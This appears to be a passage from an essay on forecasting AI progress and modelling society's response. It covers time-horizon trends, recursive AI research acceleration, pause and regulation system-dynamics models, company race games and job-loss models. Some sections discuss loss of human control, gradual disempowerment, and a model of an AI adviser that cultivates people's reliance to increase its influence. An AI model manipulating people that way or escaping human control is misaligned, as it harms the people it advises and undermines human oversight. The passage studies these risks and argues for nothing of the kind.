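METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, give the same tasks to the AI, and fit a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve passes 50 percent is the system's *time horizon*. METR also reads off the length at 80 percent, which is always much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes this second figure as more useful for deciding how much work to hand over unchecked. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, where it is usually clear whether the result works.

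AI time horizons, the length of tasks that systems can complete, have grown exponentially, and the doubling time has shrunk. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Going from two-hour tasks to a month's work, about 167 hours, takes 6.4 doublings, which is 3.7 years at the historical pace and 2.4 years at the 2025 pace. The forecaster has to choose which pace to extrapolate, because the past trend doesn't determine which one will hold.

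The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, used METR's time-horizon measure to predict when AI would fully automate programming. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that they did not know which time horizon corresponded to full automation, or whether any finite one did. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

Tests can also differ greatly from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such extrapolations with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a serious problem for anyone who reads a time horizon as the length of job a company can delegate, but it matters less to a forecaster who only wants to know whether progress is speeding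 up.

A trend line leaves out what caused past progress. Extending it means assuming that those causes, including money, chips and public tolerance, will continue to drive progress. A trend line also can't distinguish between cases like the three mining towns, whose records looked identical until one ran short of ore.

### When AI does the research

The second kind of model tries to explain the trend. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, so that at A = 2 the same computers do twice as much useful work as at A = 1. Let L stand for the amount of research labour. A common assumption is:

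growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

The number λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work or wait for the same computers. The number β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, doubling software quality halves the speed at which the same staff can improve it.

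When people do all the research, this equation produces steady progress only if the staff keeps growing. If λ and β are equal and the staff grows by 30 percent a year, the software's rate of improvement settles at 30 percent a year.

Now suppose that AI systems do the research, and that better software supplies proportionally more research labour. L is then proportional to A, and leaving out a constant, the equation becomes:

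growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even though machines do all the work. The table shows three cases that all start at A = 1 with a continuously compounded growth rate of 50 percent a year.

| Year | λ − β = 0.5 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
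| 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 16.0 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 4 | Infinite | 7.4 | 4.0 |

The three cases are hard to tell apart after one year but differ widely after four. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the first column only shows that something missing from the equation, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, must slow the growth before year 4.

In Forrester's terms, the quality of AI software in this model is a stock, and improvements are its inflow. Better software does more research, which creates a reinforcing loop, but it also leaves fewer easy ideas to find, which creates a balancing loop. While people do most of the research, better software adds little to the total labour, and progress depends mainly on hiring. As AI takes over more of the work, the reinforcing loop gets stronger, and it ends up dominant if λ exceeds β. Growth that was steady for decades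 can therefore accelerate without any change in the equations, just as the population in the earlier example stopped growing without any change in its birth rate.

As with the pollution curve in World2, the most dramatic results depend on the values of λ and β, for which there is little evidence. The forecasters have one advantage over Forrester, because laboratories already use AI for research and can start to measure the disputed part of the relationship.

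### Adding an economy

In the equation above, the whole loop runs inside AI companies. *GATE* (2025), a model by the research group Epoch AI, has a longer loop that runs through the world economy. In the model, investors pay for computing power and research, which allows AI to do more kinds of work. This raises output, and part of the extra output goes into more computing power. Epoch AI calls this an "automation feedback loop" in its documentation.

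Its research equation has the same form as the one above, with spending in place of labour. Computing power is an ordinary stock:

yearly change in computing power = spending on new hardware × computing power per dollar − depreciation

Hardware wears out or becomes obsolete at about 30 percent a year, so a world with 100 units of computing power must add 30 a year to stay at 100. *GATE* also has limits to growth. Building chips faster costs disproportionately more, since a new chip factory often takes about two years to start production. Epoch AI capped usable computing power at a level calculated from 1 percent of the solar energy the Earth receives. Hardware and software also improve more slowly as they approach a maximum. If hardware could improve at most 10,000-fold, its growth rate would halve by the time it was 100 times better, other things being equal.

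GATE differs from a system dynamics model mainly in who makes the decisions. Forrester's rules described what managers actually did, whereas in GATE a single imaginary planner decides how the whole world saves and invests to maximise consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner also knows in advance how automation will unfold. A planner with this foresight would never make the stockroom manager's mistake of ordering too much because earlier orders had not yet arrived. GATE is therefore a poor tool for studying whether companies might build far too many data centres. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about how far automation will go, but the planner still acts for the good of everyone.

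Epoch AI modelled a planner's choices to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. As a result, its model has no wages, interest rates or prices. Nordhaus, an economist, criticised World2 for leaving out prices, and the same criticism applies to this model, even though it follows the economic tradition.

### What lies outside the models

The three kinds of model draw the line between endogenous and exogenous in different places:

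| Model | What it calculates | What the forecaster sets |
|---|---|---|
| METR trend | The fitted curve only | The doubling time, and whether it will keep shrinking |
| AI Futures Model | Progress in AI software, and AI's contribution to it | Growth in computing power and human research staff, and any deliberate slowdown |
| GATE | Investment, computing power, automation and output | Caps on training, taxes, subsidies, and whether displaced workers find other work |

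Two of these models include regulation, but only as something the user imposes. A GATE user can cap the size of training runs or tax hardware, which slows automation, but nothing that happens in the simulated economy makes a cap more likely. A user can also assume that every worker who loses a job to AI leaves the labour force permanently. Output keeps growing, and the model includes no votes or protests by those workers.

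GATE also models adoption in little detail. Its builders acknowledge that it leaves out retraining, job searches, moves to another region, and rules that would stop machines from replacing judges or lawyers. It cannot represent companies racing one another or holding back a product, and because it assumes one planner for the whole world, it cannot represent rivalry between countries.

The AI Futures Project considers politics mostly outside its equations. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has one ending in which the leading company slows down and another in which it races ahead. It draws on war games and expert comments as well as extrapolated trends. When the group revised its dates in November 2026, it assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A public reaction strong enough to restrain the companies would violate the forecast's main condition, and the model does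 not estimate how likely that is.

Leaving out society's response can be a sensible choice. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* excludes UK government action so that officials can test policies against each scenario. Similarly, a run of the AI Futures Model without a slowdown is useful to someone deciding whether to order one. But such a run is a scenario, and the group publishes it as a forecast with dates.

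Forrester held technology constant in World2, whereas the AI forecasters let technology respond and hold politics constant, so each side leaves out what the other considers most important.

### How the AI 2027 forecasts have held up

The AI forecasters have one great advantage over the builders of World3, because their dates are close enough to test. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. According to a note added later, 2027 had been the forecasters' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in general, and their median dates were somewhat later.

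Two months later, the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised the mathematics in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of the curves behind the forecast assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take about 10 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into ten times the length of the first, so if the first takes five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether today's systems can do an hour's work or a second's. AI's present abilities, which ought to be the main evidence, therefore hardly affect the date. Such a curve needs an explanation of why doublings would speed up, and titotal thought the forecasters had offered very little.

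The feedback equation is one possible explanation, and the group put more of its effort into modelling that feedback. Its forecasts have moved a good deal since:

| Date | AI Futures Project's view |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding comes 3 to 5 years later than in the earlier model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone moves from late 2029 to mid 2028 |
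| August 2026 | Dates become slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Full automation of AI research is likely in 2027 |

*AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) attributes the December change largely to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The April change appeared in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The milestones differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, over 19 months the group's dates moved years later and then returned almost to where they began.

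The group also compared its story with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in the story, and they raised the figure to about 75 percent in July 2026. Few of the world modellers' critics or defenders had such specific predictions to check. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing a result that showed they had predicted faster progress than occurred.

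Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the general public and people with the best records in forecasting geopolitics had underestimated progress most. AI experts and Todd himself had also expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

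### The evidence from Anthropic

The forecast for 2027 came after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks from August 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

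Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an internal index of abilities were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

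That 80 percent matters most to the forecasts, because it measures the strength of the reinforcing loop. It is also the hardest part for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Scientists in 1972 had to wait for World3's equations, but they eventually got them.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much effective research labour would have to increase to double the overall pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training, so doubling the pace through software alone would require software to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and this computing power matter equally, the exponent on labour, λ, is about 0.5, so effective labour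 must rise by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.

The balancing loop raises the requirement further because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a speed-up that does not keep growing will fade. Allowing for several months of this effect, Cotra estimated that AI must be making researchers about ten times as productive. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had reported a speed-up of about 12 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported METR's conclusion that no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns had yet appeared.

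Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's findings to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive simulation had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 percent chance of occurring by November 2026. They then kept only the simulated futures in which it occurred. In those, AI systems that could replace the best human AI researchers arrived at a median date of February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the speed-up in May to be only 1.2 times. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid 2027 to mid 2028. All the forecasters on the team concluded that such systems would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

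It was right to move the forecast after such a surprise, but the new dates are less reliable than the old ones were supposed to be, because they come from rare runs of a model that had just failed a test. Nebel and colleagues' recalibrated World3 had a similar weakness. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong but could not reach a firm conclusion.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that computing power for experiments probably explained much of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more computers, and METR had not ruled out that Anthropic did so. In one model he used, doubling the growth of that computing power would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

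He also doubted the staff polls. If AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. He calculated that this implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

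The comparison is a good check on enthusiasm, but it probably understates the effect. OpenAI's researchers compared the latest AI with an older system that already helped them, while the equation requires a comparison with no AI at all. Tadepalli thought the true figure was higher than the survey implied, though not much higher. The disagreement leaves the size of the loop very uncertain, even at the company outsiders have studied most closely.

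### Using such a model to judge a policy

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. Smaller-scale research would continue. He also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which companies could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version.

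The AI Futures Project ran these measures through its model almost at once. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave these median results:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model starts six weeks later | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it automates nearly all white-collar work |
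| 60- to 90-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland thought the first figure slightly too low. It is small mainly because research continues during the six weeks, adding to the company's stock of better methods, which the delayed model can use when training starts. A waiting period has a larger effect because it cuts the reinforcing loop itself each time a new model appears.

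This is the kind of policy experiment Forrester wanted governments to run, and somebody ran it within a day of the announcement. As with the early and late starts to World3's stabilised run, the comparison between measures is probably more reliable than any single figure. The experiment also shows that delaying a project by six weeks need not delay its consequences by six weeks.

However, the estimate covers only one effect of the delay. Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The length of the postponement, two or three days, does not show how much safer the model will be. The estimate also leaves out the possibility that other companies will follow Anthropic's example or take its customers, or that a government will treat the announcement as a precedent. Lifland argued for a much longer pause, partly to signal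 seriousness to China before negotiations. Whether that would work depends on how the Chinese leadership responds, which the figures in the table cannot help anyone judge.

### Does AI set the pace, or does society?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the starting point of all these forecasts. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) distinguishes the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products across society. Products and adoption do not advance as quickly as methods. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors for decades, until they rearranged their buildings and work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take decades to transform the economy too, and longer wherever mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand proof of safety.

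They also doubted that AI could learn everything in a laboratory. Developers of self-driving cars needed years of careful driving on real roads, because each stage of use produced the data for the next. If much valuable work is like this, AI research could accelerate while AI's ability to run a hospital improved only as fast as hospitals allowed it to be used.

Kokotajlo's group has a good answer to the point about adoption. The loop in their model does not depend on hospitals or factories adopting AI. The first users are the AI companies' own researchers, who have strong reasons to change their habits quickly, and METR's findings suggest that they have done so. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, added in a 2025 reply that doctors and other professionals had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. The forecasters also expect an AI better than any expert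 to do much of the slow work of redesigning companies.

The two groups later published a list of points they agreed on. Both thought that AI would behave like a normal technology until it became far more general and capable than it then was, and that such a powerful AI, if it came soon, would not be normal. They disagreed about whether it would come soon, and much of that disagreement concerns the learning problem. Tadepalli pointed out that METR's report does not help resolve this, because it measured progress in automating AI research, while the sceptics had mainly doubted that success there would carry over to fields where data come slowly from the outside world. Naam's comparison supports the sceptics on a narrower point, since it showed a large gap between tests and real work even inside the companies that build AI.

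Slow adoption would give a society more time to adapt, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor are less alarmed than the forecasters. Forrester's work on delays makes this less reassuring. Legislators often react to effects they can see, so if those effects appear years after the capabilities that cause them, the laws will also come late, and capabilities will keep growing in the meantime. Whether the delay protects people or leaves them unprepared depends on how fast capabilities grow and how fast society adapts, so a model needs to include both to predict the outcome.

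## Can AI progress and society's response go into one model?

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, a June 2026 forum post by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, describes an attempt to model technology and politics together. In their simulation, harm from AI angers the public, which leads to regulation that slows AI down. The small team worked at AI Safety Camp, a programme for short research projects, and wrote the post mainly for activists and policymakers who want to know what might bring about a pause.

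### The pause model

The team began by writing short stories about causes and effects. Some members checked the stories against published research, while others drew them as mind maps, then turned the maps into stocks and flows. When they could not write a rule for a step, or the simulation gave absurd results, they took this to mean they did not understand the step and went back to reading. They included a component in the model only if it completed a feedback loop from one of the stories.

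The model has three layers. The bottom layer, Reality, holds the technical and commercial forces that drive AI. These feed into Perception, which covers both present harms and the harms that people expect. Perception feeds into Response, where activists, industry and public concern shape regulation at home and abroad. Regulation then acts on the bottom layer and closes the circle. The main loops are these:

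| Loop | How it works |
|---|---|
| Capability growth | Better AI provides better research tools and attracts investment, which lead to better AI |
| Safety research | Better AI gives safety researchers better tools and systems to study, but also raises the amount of control they need |
| Public grievance | Loss of control and costs to society make people angry, and the resulting regulation limits capabilities |
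| Industry lobbying | The economy comes to depend on AI, which pays for lobbying against a pause and lets AI grow further |

AI forecasters model the first loop in more detail, but their models lack the grievance and lobbying loops.

Most quantities run on a scale from 0 to 1. For capabilities, 1 means full artificial general intelligence, at which point the team expects many of the model's assumptions to fail. The scale is also continuous, so harms appear as a smooth "incident rate", although real harms often come as a scandal or an accident whose timing nobody could predict. The model therefore cannot show a single disaster changing the politics of AI in a week.

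The team's main conclusion is that each step from an incident to a law takes time and weakens the signal. If the public notices 80 percent of the harm, 80 percent of this awareness becomes concern, and so on through political pressure, legislation and enforcement, only a third of the original signal remains after the five steps. The team therefore favours anything that removes a step or speeds one up, such as laws that make companies disclose incidents. A step can also amplify the signal, for example when voters react to what an accident implies about the future, or when politicians act before voters demand it. If one of the five steps multiplied the signal by 1.5, about 60 percent would get through.

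These percentages are illustrations, and the model's settings are mostly judgements too. The team has not yet run a sensitivity analysis, as Heath and colleagues did for World3 with a million runs, and says it lacked the time and tools. Until someone runs one, the pause model offers a well-organised list of hypotheses, and its curves are not evidence for any of them.

### A race between capacity and its limiter

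The team also built a much smaller model, which is easier to judge because its behaviour follows from two equations. A capacity, such as AI's capabilities, grows by itself, and a limiter, such as regulation, tries to catch up with it:

yearly change in capacity = a × (capacity − limiter)

yearly change in limiter = b × (capacity − limiter)

Capacity grows in proportion to the part of it that the limiter does not yet cover. The same gap spurs the limiter to grow. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

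yearly change in gap = (a − b) × gap

If b is larger than a, the gap closes and capacity levels off. If b is smaller, the gap grows exponentially. If they are equal, the gap stays constant and capacity grows in a straight line. This matches what the team reports, that the ratio of the two rates decides the shape of the curve while everything else changes only its scale. The table starts with a capacity of 1, no limiter, and a = 0.5:

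| Year | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 23.4 |

Capacity settles at 2 when b = 1, while the gap doubles about every 2.8 years when b = 0.25. The limiter grows in all three columns. In the last column it grows faster every year but never catches up. A government could therefore adopt a record number of new AI rules each year and still be losing control.

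The model implies that a one-off burst of regulation does less than a rule that tightens automatically as AI advances. But even a limiter that eventually stops growth may stop it at too high a level. Capacity levels off at b ÷ (b − a) times its level when the limiter started, so with b = 0.55 it grows elevenfold first. Each year without a limiter raises the final level by 65 percent.

These results depend on the form of the equations, in which the limiter reacts at once to the present gap. Legislators usually react to the gap as it was some years earlier. If a = 0.5 and b = 1, as in the first column, and capacity never shrinks, a delay has these effects:

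| Delay in the limiter's response | Capacity levels off at |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| 1 year | 2.6 |
| 2 years | 5.8 |
| 4 years | about 110 |
| 6 years | never |

The limiter's response is still twice as strong as capacity growth, but it can't stop that growth if the delay is longer than about five and a half years. The outcome therefore depends on the delay as well as the ratio, and the full pause model has delays throughout the process of passing a law. The table supports the team's case for transparency laws better than the original equations do, because halving a two-year delay cuts the ceiling by more than half.

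The two rates need not stay constant either. If AI speeds up its own development enough to double a from 0.5 to 1, the limiter with b = 1 no longer stops it. Lobbying can lower b as the industry gets richer, and a frightening accident can raise it. Using the small model on a real policy would require measuring both rates, and so far nobody has a common unit for AI capability and regulation.

### Losing influence without a takeover

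The pause model assumes that people can still regulate AI if they are angry enough. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) questions this, arguing that people could lose control of society through many small improvements in AI, even if no system ever seizes power.

Their argument starts from the reasons why large institutions serve people at all. People vote and choose what to buy, and institutions also need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work, that reason weakens in each of three areas:

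- **Economy.** Companies need fewer workers, so people earn a smaller share of income and have less say as consumers.
- **Culture.** AI produces more of what people read and watch, and so does more to shape their opinions.
- **State.** Governments need people less as taxpayers, officials and police, and have less to fear from their displeasure.

Each loss makes the others worse. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-made media can make those laws popular. A remedy in one area may also move the problem to another. For example, a state that taxes AI companies to support the unemployed comes to depend more on those companies and less on its citizens.

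This theory describes feedback in words, but a modeller could name its stocks, such as people's share of national income, the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, and the share of published material that people write. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some measurements, including the share of GDP that goes to AI, but do not say how far the loss must go before nobody can reverse it. That threshold depends on how strongly the losses reinforce each other. Suppose that each point people lose in their share of income reduces their political influence by half a point, and each point of lost influence reduces their share of income by another half a point. An initial loss of 10 points of income share then grows to 13.3 points and stops. If both effects are 0.9 points, it grows to 53 points. If both are 1 point, it continues until people have no share left.

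A reinforcing loop does not by itself lead to disaster, and "mutually reinforcing" describes all three cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to estimate how much governments' attention to citizens falls when less of their revenue comes from taxing wages. Political scientists have studied a similar question in countries whose governments depend on oil revenue, though an oil-funded state still needs people to run its ministries.

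Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, that Kulveit and colleagues use feedback only where it increases the risk and leave out the balancing loops. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, but he would expect people to organise, resist and fight over AI long before the end. He thinks the greatest disruption may come before powerful AI exists, because people expect it. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. He calls such a disruption a social singularity.

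He is right that the omission biases the story towards disaster. But the theory also gives a reason to think that opposition will weaken. Strikes work because employers need workers, so the balancing loop weakens as the reinforcing loop advances. The outcome then depends largely on whether people resist while they still have leverage, a question of timing like the one in the small model of capacity and its limiter. Jedlička offers no equations, and his historical examples cannot show which loop is stronger. His idea does fit into the pause model, which treats both present and expected harms as causes of regulation.

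### Putting numbers on single links

Some researchers have begun to work on one connection at a time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who either follows an AI adviser's advice or does what they would have done anyway. The probability of following the advice is a stock that grows with use and fades with disuse. An adviser that cultivates this reliance gains more influence over the person, which it can use to increase reliance further. The fading creates a balancing loop. The model omits that sensible people often use the information in advice to make their own plan. For instance, a driver whose navigation app suggests an odd turning may guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route.

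The first step of the grievance loop has better evidence. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public opinion in several countries, found that people who consider AI riskier and more consequential want stricter safety rules. Its researchers expect these preferences to change as people encounter more AI, so a model should not treat them as fixed. They also found that elite respondents were less likely to put safety before innovation. This could be one point where public concern weakens before it becomes law, but the survey does not measure how much legislation follows from people's preferences.

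*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models what happens to public trust when governments use AI to make decisions and something goes wrong. Each controversy reduces trust and makes further controversies more likely. Leaving trust aside, suppose the public carries over 70 percent of its agitation from one period to the next, and the controversies of one period add another 20 percent. Agitation then falls by a tenth each period. If controversies add 35 percent instead, it grows by 5 percent each period.

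From the full version, Lai and colleagues conclude that a system with high trust can be fragile and one with low trust can be stable. This is less surprising given that their equations are linear. People's initial trust in the system therefore doesn't affect how strongly they react to a scandal, and the level of trust does not appear in the stability condition. Lai and colleagues also assume that more trust produces more controversy, reasoning that people pay more attention when a trusted system fails, and they describe this as a modelling choice. The result is still a useful warning against treating high approval ratings as proof that a system will survive a scandal.

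### Companies that watch one another

The pause model treats the AI industry as one block, but economists have modelled the rivalry inside it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies each choose how fast to improve their AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate that is slower than full speed. If the more advanced company passes the threshold, it risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits, and the risk increases the further the company goes beyond it.

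This resembles the small model of a capacity and its limiter, in which the limiter speeds up when it falls behind. But here safety advances at its own pace, and the response comes from the companies, which may slow down because they fear losing everything.

Each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Suppose that profits grow by 30 percent a year when both companies race at full speed, and that safety advances at half that speed. If the companies keep pace with safety, profits grow by only 15 percent a year, so racing earns them the other 15 percent. Both do better by pacing themselves if racing brings a disaster risk equivalent to at least 15 percent a year:

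risk needed = (1 − speed of safety progress) × growth in profits from racing

Even then, each company will hold back only if it expects the other to do so. Fudenberg and Koh found that racing is the only stable outcome when risk is low, and pacing is the only one when risk is high. At intermediate risk either can last, so one industry could race while an identical one paces, depending on what each company believes about the other. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, and secrecy makes it harder, because a company that hides its progress can build up a lead before its rival reacts.

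The companies in this model care only about their own profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would slow down at a lower level of risk. A 15 percent yearly chance of ruin is far more than most people would accept for the companies' sake, which is an argument for involving governments, although the model does not include any. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a bleaker result with a different model. Above a certain market size, companies race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. In both models, the risk depends on incentives as well as on the technology, and policy can change the incentives.

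Experiments can test whether real people behave like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. They tended to copy their rival's previous choice, which had a far clearer influence on them than the level of private risk that the experimenters set. The researchers then fitted a model with four kinds of player, such as those who are always safe and those who are safe under certain conditions, and it reproduced the direction of the results. Croson and colleagues took the same approach to the beer game. Players in an experiment are very different from the boards of AI companies, but a response estimated from their behaviour is still a better starting point for a model than an invented one.

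### Jobs, taxes and spending

Models of employment have gone furthest in using real data. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, models AI that learns from workers, makes them more productive, and replaces them if they and their employers cannot agree on new terms. In the model, using American data, productivity triples and employment falls by 23 percent. Half of that fall comes in the first five years, and would be nearly twice the job loss in the recession that began in 2007.

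The model can settle into one of three states: no AI; limited AI, with more job creation but higher unemployment; or AI that improves without limit, with employment gains. Wang and Wong also found that, for plausible parameter values, the starting point does not determine the path, and the economy can generate its own cycles. Quoting only the 23 percent figure leaves out this uncertainty.

An Australian team used system dynamics for a similar question in *Generative AI may create a socioeconomic tipping point through labour displacement*. Its model has a loop familiar from ordinary recessions. Companies replace workers with AI, the workers have less to spend, companies sell less, and they cut more jobs. In the simulations, a moderate rise in AI capital relative to labour doubles the share of people who are unemployed or want more work, and reduces disposable income per person by about a quarter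 by 2050. The team concludes that governments would have to intervene. Users can test interventions in the model, but it doesn't simulate voters' anger leading governments to adopt them, so it leaves out half of the feedback between AI and society.

To find out which taxes could reach the profits from AI, Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, simulated many individual households along with companies, a government and the rest of the world. He tracked every payment so that one party's spending is always another's income. Wealthy households in the model react to taxes. For example, they aim to move 2 percent of their shares abroad for every percentage point of wealth tax, a figure he took from research on migration by the rich. This is policy resistance in Forrester's sense, but its strength is based on data.

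In Wossnig's model, the effect of a tax on inequality depends on who owns the AI. Wealth taxes greatly reduce inequality in a country that owns it. In a country that imports it, much of the profit leaves as a licence fee, which taxes on companies, robots or computing largely miss. Only a tax where the money is earned or crosses the border reaches it. Wossnig presents these results as rankings of policies under stated assumptions, and he tested how they change when he varies the settings. An earlier version gave a more dramatic result, which he corrected after finding that he had calibrated it badly. Automation follows a scenario that the modeller chooses, so taxes in the model do not slow it down.

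### Do the numbers mean anything?

Critics of system dynamics have long complained that it encourages what philosophers call reification, treating an abstraction as if it were a real thing. They argue that a vague idea such as "public grievance" looks settled once it has a value of 0.4.

Simulations in Moosavihaghighi's *System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact*, a paper for the 2025 System Dynamics Conference, suggest that, without intervention, the expansion of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek may raise American unemployment to 6.5 percent. Interest rates, trade and the rest of the AI industry also affect unemployment, and economists struggle to forecast the total a year ahead. Giving the effect of one company to one decimal place therefore inspires more confidence than any model of this kind can justify. The model's feedback loops, in which cheap AI spreads faster and replaces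 more workers, may still be worth discussing.

WillPetillo and colleagues reply that building the pause model had the opposite effect on them. Having to put a number on each connection exposed assumptions they had never examined and left them with a longer list of things they did not know. They regard the diagram of causes as the product and use the model's output mainly to check the diagram for consistency.

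This is a good defence of building a model, but a weaker one of using a model someone else built. The team designed the adjustable settings for activists and policymakers, who will see a curve respond when they move a slider but will not have gone through the months of doubt that went into building the model. The team's consistency check is to reconsider the model's logic whenever an outcome seems implausible. This catches mistakes but can also remove any result that might have changed somebody's mind. Under that rule, Forrester's student would have deleted the odd diabetes result that doctors turned out to recognise.

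Scoring variables from 0 to 1 can also make a model's results depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose AI capability is 0.8 and control is 0.6 in one year, and they are 0.5 and 0.3 in another. The gap is 0.2 both times. But if nobody has defined what half of full AI capability means, squaring all the numbers would be equally valid, and the gaps would then be 0.28 and 0.16. This can change the results because grievance and regulation in such a model respond to gaps and amounts. Wossnig avoids the problem by working in money, and Wang and Wong by working in jobs.

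The pause model could adopt some of that discipline while still modelling politics. It might measure capability by the length of tasks that AI can complete, and regulation by the number of months between an incident and a binding rule. Measuring this delay would be especially useful, because the small model is so sensitive to it and historians can count the months for aviation, medicines and nuclear power. Quantities such as defeatism among researchers have no natural unit, so the honest approach is to try several scales and report only the conclusions that hold under all of them.

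## Can AI build these models, or judge between them?

WillPetillo and colleagues spent months turning stories about AI politics into stocks and flows. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now draft a stock-and-flow model from a page of text in about a minute. If the drafts are good, Forrester's method would take far less work. People would then have many plausible models of the same society and need a way to choose between them.

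### From text to diagram

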